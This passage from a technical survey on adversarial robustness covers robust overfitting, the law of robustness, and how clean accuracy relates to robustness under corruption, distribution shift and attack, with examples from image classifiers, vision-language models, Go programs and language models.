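The attack increases the error due to b but not the error due to a. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the smallest-weight exact fit recovers half of w*, so a = b = 0.5. Its ordinary error is 0.50 and its worst-case error at ε = 0.4 is 0.77. Shrinking all its weights by a quarter stops it from fitting the labels exactly, which raises the ordinary error to 0.53 but lowers the worst-case error to 0.73. A penalty on large weights works in the same way, by reducing b faster than it increases a.

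Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in adversarially trained linear classifiers: a weight penalty or early stopping lowered both test error and robust error. With almost no penalty, training maximises the smallest margin over all examples. This requires many small weights, all of which an ℓ∞ attack can exploit. A stronger penalty leads to a large average margin and concentrates the weights on fewer coordinates. Flipping enough training labels also lowered robust error, because the classifier could no longer fit the data, but a well-chosen penalty always worked better.

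Avoiding interpolation does not guarantee robustness, though. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear problem in which one signal direction, among many nuisance directions, determines the label. With 50,000 nuisance directions of variance 1 and a signal of variance 100, two predictors have a test error of about 0.25. One is the best combination of 15 training examples, and it predicts about 26 on training points whose label is 1. The other fits 500 examples exactly.

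Their formulas imply that the nuisance weights have length 0.43 in the first predictor and 0.05 in the second. Moving an input by about 1% of its typical length can therefore change the first prediction by 1, the label's standard deviation. The input has to move almost nine times as far to change the second prediction as much. The interpolating model is more robust here, but it also had 33 times as much data.

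### Robust overfitting

Deep networks overfit most clearly during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training data but raises it on test data. This rarely happens in ordinary training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255, stopping early reduced robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. With early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time, so some of the progress credited to newer methods may have come from avoiding overfitting.

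A network can overfit in this way and still classify clean images well, as the earlier hypercube distribution shows. Its last coordinate gives the label unless an attacker reverses it, and the only robust alternative is to memorise the label of each corner. A network could use the last coordinate everywhere except within ε of a training example, where it outputs that example's label. It would make no errors on clean test data or on the training set under attack, but it would fail under attack at every corner missing from the training set. Storing these exceptions takes around d parameters per training example, or nd in total.

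Robustness at every corner requires a much larger network. If networks of a given size could be robust for every labelling of the 2^(d−1) corners, they could fit every labelling, so their VC dimension would be at least 2^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the network would need exponentially many. More generally, Li, Jin and colleagues proved in 2022 that for well-separated classes, a moderately large network can be robust on the training set, but in the worst case only one of exponential size can be robust on new data. This holds even when a linear classifier makes no test errors. Real images may be much easier than the worst case.

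Algorithmic stability offers an explanation for the role of training time. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, analysed several computers that train on separate data and repeatedly average their parameters. For T steps of size α on n examples in total, with a smooth convex loss, they proved that

expected robust generalisation gap ≤ 2AαT(Bε + A/n).

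Here A limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and B limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the input. The paper credits Xiao and others with the earlier version for a single computer.

The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. In ordinary training, a step on a shared example does not move the two models further apart. In adversarial training, the two models train on different perturbations of that example, so each step can add up to 2αBε to the distance between them, however large the training set is. The term with ε therefore does not shrink as n grows.

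Longer training also reduces the training loss, so the best stopping time balances this against the growth in the robust generalisation gap. If all the constants are 1 and n = 50,000, the best value of αT is about 224 without an attack but only 3.2 at ε = 0.1. In experiments with logistic regression on 100 examples, the gap grew with both ε and T, consistent with the bound.

Other bounds give ε a much smaller role. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, describe one based on how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights. Its main term is proportional to

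(b + ε) · D√(h ln(Dh)) / (γ√n),

multiplied by a measure of the weights' size, where b is the largest input length, D the number of layers, h their width and γ the score margin. For CIFAR-10 images b is about 55, so an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5 raises this term by less than 1%. Both bounds are only upper limits, so neither tells us how much the gap must grow under attack. The second also gets worse as a network gets wider or deeper, if nothing else changes.

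### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly. Their law of robustness assumes that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, as points on a high-dimensional sphere do. With inputs of length about 1, a function with Lipschitz constant L then rarely strays from its average by much more than L/√d. If a model has p parameters and fits the training labels clearly better than the noise level, then with high probability

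L ≳ √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The parameters must have limited size, and small changes to them must have small effects. Otherwise a single parameter with enough decimal places could encode all the labels.

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn. For its training error to fall below the noise level, f must correlate with the label noise zᵢ, so the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) must exceed some constant c. But the noise is random, and f varies by only about L/√d, so this average is typically around L/√(nd). The chance that it exceeds c is about exp(−c²nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent only about eᵖ noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit the noise this well, p must be at least about c²nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

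For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Leaving out the constants, the law gives:

| Parameters p | Smallest possible L | Distance needed to move from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.036 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 0.2 |
| 154 million | 1 | 2 |

Fitting 50,000 labels takes roughly 50,000 parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. This calculation treats photographs as spread over a sphere in d = 3,072 dimensions, but the concentration measurements described earlier suggest they are not. If their effective dimension were 100, 5 million parameters would be enough for L ≈ 1.

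Under these assumptions, a network must be large to fit the data smoothly, but adding parameters only lowers the law's minimum for L and does not necessarily make the trained network smoother. Frei and colleagues' theorem on implicit bias, for example, predicts fragile networks however many hidden units they have. Size can also be a disadvantage under attack. Peng and Yang report that Hassani and Javanmard found that in one regression model the lowest ordinary error occurs with more parameters than examples, but that such large models do not reach the lowest worst-case error as attacks get stronger.

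In 2023, Wu, Huang and Zhang extended the law to any distribution on a bounded region. They proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), whatever the number of parameters, because neighbours among n points in such a region can be only about n^(−1/d) apart, and their noisy labels often differ. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072. Extra parameters therefore cannot keep a fit smooth when data are dense in a few dimensions, but the bound places almost no constraint on models of images.

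### From smoothness to the robust generalisation gap

The law concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, not how it performs under attack on new data. More and colleagues tried to connect the two for squared loss. Let v be the average variance of the label noise and R the ordinary training loss. They proved that a model with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

robust generalisation gap ≥ v − (√R + Lε)².

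An attack changes the model's output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√R + Lε)². The robust test loss is at least the ordinary test loss, which no model can reduce below v. The robust test loss therefore exceeds the robust training loss by at least v − (√R + Lε)².

For exact fitting, R = 0 and the bound is v − (Lε)². With v = 0.25 and L = 2 it gives:

| ε | Lower bound on the gap |
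|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

The bound is largest when there is no attack. In that case it reflects only ordinary overfitting, where a model that has memorised noise does worse on new data than on its training data, so it does not isolate any drawback of robustness. The bound also falls as ε grows, while the gap that Hosseini and colleagues measured rose.

More and colleagues then used Rademacher complexity to convert the gap into a lower bound on L. For the whole class of Lipschitz functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d). For functions with a low robust loss, it also depends on ε, which they interpret as a change in how L must scale. But a function's ordinary loss is never higher than its robust loss, so the bound with ε = 0 also applies to these functions, and it is always stronger. For nearly exact fitting with v = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the bound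 levels off at 5 as n grows, while the bound with ε = 0 keeps increasing. The dependence on ε is therefore a weakness of the bound and does not show that attacks change how smooth a model must be.

None of these bounds includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that it would appear only with an extra assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry, so their results do not show whether larger models have smaller robust generalisation gaps.

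## What accuracy predicts across real models

More accurate image classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted images and on photographs from new sources. Part of this is automatic, because if corruption adds the same number of errors to two models, the one with fewer errors on clean images still has fewer in total. But even a very accurate classifier can fail on every image under adversarial attack if it wasn't trained to resist such attacks.

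### Total error and extra error

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the ImageNet-C benchmark to separate a model's total error on corrupted images from the error that corruption adds. Let E(f) be a classifier's test error and E(f; c, s) its error under corruption c at strength s. The corruption error compares total errors with those of AlexNet,

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f; c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet; c, s),

which puts mild and severe corruptions on a common scale. The relative corruption error first subtracts the errors that each model makes on clean images:

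RelCE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f; c, s) − E(f)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet; c, s) − E(AlexNet)].

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Averaged over the benchmark's 15 corruptions, its total error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. But the extra error that corruption added was 105% of AlexNet's, so ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images only because it did better on clean ones.

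The second measure is also biased. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so corruption can raise its error by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 points for ResNet-50. The opposite bias can favour very accurate models, since a disturbance may have to be strong to raise their error by many points.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared models that differed in architecture, training-set size and length of training. They found that clean accuracy predicts accuracy on many kinds of new data very well. The relation is close to a straight line if both accuracies are first transformed with Φ⁻¹:

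Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy).

This held for newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images, and for photographs from wildlife cameras.

The transformation matters because a fixed shift on the transformed scale lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points for more accurate models. The table assumes a = −0.5 and b = 1, so every model loses the same amount on that scale.

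| Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.3% | 19.7 points |
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 points |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 points |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a model copes better with the shift itself. Researchers instead measure how far a model lies above the line, which they call its effective robustness.

The two Gaussian classes from the earlier discussion of sample size offer one possible explanation for such a line. A linear classifier with weights w has accuracy Φ(w·m/(σ‖w‖)). If the shift multiplies the class mean m by α and the noise σ by γ, the accuracy becomes Φ(αw·m/(γσ‖w‖)). Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is therefore multiplied by α/γ for every w, so all linear classifiers lie on one line.

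The argument fails if the shift adds variation mainly in directions where the original data varied little. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can then differ widely in accuracy under the shift, like the two planar classifiers that made no test errors but had error rates of 8% and 49% in noise. Miller and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on changes in the data's covariance. They found weaker correlations for some CIFAR-10-C corruptions and for tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Training can also move a model off the line. For example, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks improved on noisy images but got worse in fog.

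### Gradual changes in weather and style

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained small add-ons to an image generator, each of which gradually introduces one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. The 192,168 images cover six strengths of change, including zero. The table uses ImageNet-C's measures, scaled so that AlexNet scores 1, with the strength-zero images as the clean images.

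| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Total error | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.7% | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k | 76.8% | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 77.7% | 0.460 | 0.722 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.7% | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 0.445 | 0.228 |

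ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but which is more robust depends on the measure. ConvNeXt-B makes fewer errors in total, while DeiT3-B's accuracy drops less as the changes get stronger. ResNet-152 is ten points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet but makes just as many errors on this test. They also score almost the same on the strength-zero images, so part of ResNet-152's advantage does not carry over to generated images.

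The paper lists ImageNet accuracies for 16 classifiers trained only on the labelled images of ImageNet-1k. Among these, the more accurate models generally have less extra error (the correlation is −0.82). Adding the six CLIP models, which were trained on captioned images from the web, changes the correlation to +0.27, because they have low extra errors despite scoring only 55–76% on ImageNet. Accuracy can therefore appear to help or hurt depending on whether the comparison mixes models with different training data.

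However, the test may favour CLIP. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP and another pre-trained model, DINOv2, to discard pictures that no longer seemed to show the right class. The filter was therefore more likely to discard pictures that confuse these two models, and both families did well on the test. The filter still served its main purpose, since people judged only 3 of 300 sampled pictures to show the wrong class.

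Larger models were generally more robust, but they were also more accurate on clean images. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated the partial correlation between model size S and shifted accuracy O with clean accuracy C held fixed. With r for the ordinary correlations, it is

(r_SO − r_SC · r_CO) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CO²)).

A partial correlation can be negative even when every ordinary correlation is strongly positive. If clean accuracy correlates at 0.95 with both model size and accuracy on shifted images, and those two correlate with each other at 0.87, their partial correlation given clean accuracy is −0.33. The measured value for the DeiT3 family was −0.358, so at a given clean accuracy the larger models did somewhat worse on shifted images. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that higher clean accuracy, not additional parameters, explains the overall improvement with size.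 But the family has only five models, and their sizes and accuracies rise almost together, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Across 16 classifiers trained on ImageNet, each extra percentage point of accuracy on clean images was associated with 0.5 to 2.5 extra points on shifted images, depending on the type of change. Rankings could also reverse as a change got stronger. For example, a standard vision transformer did best on mildly painterly images but fell behind the other architectures on strongly painterly ones.

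### Model size, data and pre-training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It tested them on six categories of disturbance: random changes in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from the COCO dataset, ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions. None of these involves a gradient-based search for the worst point near an image, so the study provides little evidence about robust error, despite its title.

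Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a disturbance causes a model to misclassify. Averaged over the six categories, it followed these trends, in percentage points:

- 55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(training images)
- 141.2 − 13.4 log₁₀(parameters)

A tenfold increase in data therefore went with a fall of about 3 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of about 13. But models with more parameters had usually seen more data, with a correlation of 0.59. Fitting both together gave

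137.7 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.5 log₁₀(parameters),

which leaves almost no separate effect of data volume. The trends cannot continue indefinitely, since the one for parameters would reach zero failures at about 35 billion.

For a given CLIP architecture, models trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust, despite the small coefficient for data. Across families, differences in data quality hide this effect. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher failure rates.

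Zimmerli and colleagues did not hold clean accuracy fixed, so their large coefficient for model size may largely reflect accuracy. This could explain why it seems to conflict with the partial correlation for DeiT3. Counting only images that a model first classifies correctly does not remove the effect of accuracy, because a more accurate model may also classify those images with a larger score margin.

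One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of training data. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on images with geometric masks and compared it with the original network on ten easy classes. Both were nearly perfect on clean images. On masked images, the original made far more errors than the fine-tuned network, which came close to human performance. The improvement extended to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colour schemes. Two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy on clean images can therefore differ greatly in robustness, depending on which disturbances they saw in training.

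Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the robustness of embeddings, before any classification. An embedding is the list of numbers a foundation model produces from an image, which other programs can use for many tasks. The researchers applied nine common edits, such as JPEG compression and blur, to each image at several strengths and found the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A larger radius means that the edits move the embedding further.

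In the CLIP family, larger models generally had larger radii, while the larger of two DINOv2 models had smaller ones. The larger CLIP models are also more accurate, so in this family higher accuracy went with greater sensitivity. But the radius does not account for the distance between classes, and an embedding can move further without changing the predicted label when the classes are further apart. In CNS-Bench, the CLIP models ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 had almost identical extra errors, 0.230 and 0.228.

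Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy for one classifier from each family. The table shows the average drop over the nine edits.

| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | Average drop | Food photographs, clean | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 4.5 points | 92.0% | 6.1 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 1.9 points | 94.1% | 4.8 points |

The more accurate classifier lost less on both datasets. However, the two classifiers also differ in size, pre-training and whether they learned from labelled examples of the task, so accuracy is only one possible explanation.

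### Models that answer questions about images

The link between accuracy and robustness is less consistent for vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, a 2024 comparison, LLaVA-13B was the most accurate model, but ViLT, an older model, lost the smallest share of its accuracy when images were corrupted.

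Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine newer models under 133 corruption settings in *VLM-RobustBench*. A model can often guess an answer from the question alone, so they divided each drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which is the accuracy a model loses when it gets no image. A value of 100% means that a corrupted image is no more useful than no image.

Across the nine models, clean accuracy and this relative drop have a correlation of −0.66 on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, and +0.37 on MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning. With only nine models, neither correlation differs clearly from zero. The MMMU-Pro figures are especially uncertain because the visual gain there is only 7 to 17 points, so small changes in accuracy become large relative drops. One model did slightly better with corrupted images than with clean ones.

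The most accurate model on each test also had the lowest total error under corruption, which again reflects its lower error before corruption.

The type of corruption mattered more than its apparent severity. On MMBench, a mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. Turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models process images in small patches, so disturbing the arrangement of pixels does more damage than changing their brightness. A benchmark's average over corruptions therefore depends on how many of each kind it includes.

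Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, reports that an earlier benchmark found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness, but gives no figure. In Erol's own test on 100 images, blur lowered the scores of both a small and a larger model by 3 points. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference in how blur affects the two models.

A model's behaviour can also change in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that 13 models gave to each possible answer. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy even as the probabilities became a less reliable guide to correctness.

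### Accuracy under attack

High accuracy gives ordinary classifiers almost no protection against worst-case perturbations of the usual size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended models, includes for comparison an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet scores 76.52% on clean images and 0% under smaller attacks of radius 4/255.

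These results do not show that all ordinary models are equally fragile, because robust accuracy cannot distinguish between models that all score zero. Comparing them would require smaller attacks or measurements of the distance to the nearest error. Rozsa and colleagues and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, both described earlier, measured such distances and reached opposite conclusions. Neither study separated the effect of accuracy from that of architecture.

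Among adversarially trained models, accuracy and robustness have risen together. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 2018 scored 87% on clean test images and 47% under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 94% and 74% at the same radius and set a record on RobustBench. Amini and colleagues later raised robust accuracy to about 75% with a method called MeanSparse. Clean accuracy was still almost six points below the 99.44% of the ordinary reference model in VanillaBench.

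These figures probably understate the real improvement since 2018, because attacks have also become stronger. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD, a search for the nearest error and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models when they introduced AutoAttack in 2020, and obtained lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. A correlation between published clean and robust accuracies can therefore be misleading if different researchers used different attacks.

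Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robustness grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. They used these trends to find more efficient combinations of model and dataset, but predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Their small test with people suggested a similar limit for humans, because some perturbed images no longer clearly show the original object. The usual assumption that the perturbation preserves the correct label fails for those images, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this radius. Zimmerli and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that larger adversarially trained models also tend to be more robust on ImageNet.

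A high score on RobustBench indicates robustness only to the type of perturbation that the leaderboard tests. Talluri describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging type for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

### Go programs and language models

A Go program can play excellently in ordinary games and still have poor adversarial robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program, by playing against a fixed copy of it. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

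The most effective strategy leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. Human experts could learn the strategy and win with it without a computer's help. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's success against normal opponents was little evidence of how it would handle them.

An attacker in Go can play any legal sequence of moves, including ones that lead far from the positions KataGo saw in training, so the result is closer to a failure on unfamiliar inputs than to an error within a distance ε. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested whether adversarial training or a different network architecture would solve the problem. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program.

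Language models can also be accurate on a standard prompt and less accurate on an equivalent one. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It considered only classification tasks on which a model had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of at least 70% but lost more than one point when the prompt's format changed or its text contained typos and similar alterations. Nine tasks met these conditions for at least one model. Because the tasks were selected for this combination of accuracy and sensitivity, the study can't be used to estimate how common it is.

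They trace part of the loss to a systematic shift in the models' outputs. Random noise in the input can shift the average output, because a curved function's average over noisy inputs can differ from its value at the clean input. The same effect produced the second-derivative term in Bishop's analysis of training with noise. If the average output moves towards a decision threshold, correct answers can become wrong even when individual outputs vary little around that average. In some cases, subtracting a constant from the output restored part of the lost accuracy.

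Zimmerli and colleagues cite work by Howe and others that found larger language models were not consistently more robust to attack, even though ordinary accuracy usually improves with size. For a model of fixed size, more computing power helped attackers more than defenders. Larger models did benefit more from additional defensive training.

Testing a model's consistency is different from attacking it or measuring its accuracy on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models scored 96–98% when they answered each question once. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and on close variants of the question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

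The drop alone does not show that small changes in a question cause the models to make errors. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time, even if the wording never changed. The drop would be smaller if the errors always occurred on the same questions. To isolate the effect of wording, we would need to compare repeated tries at one version of a question with the same number of tries across different versions.
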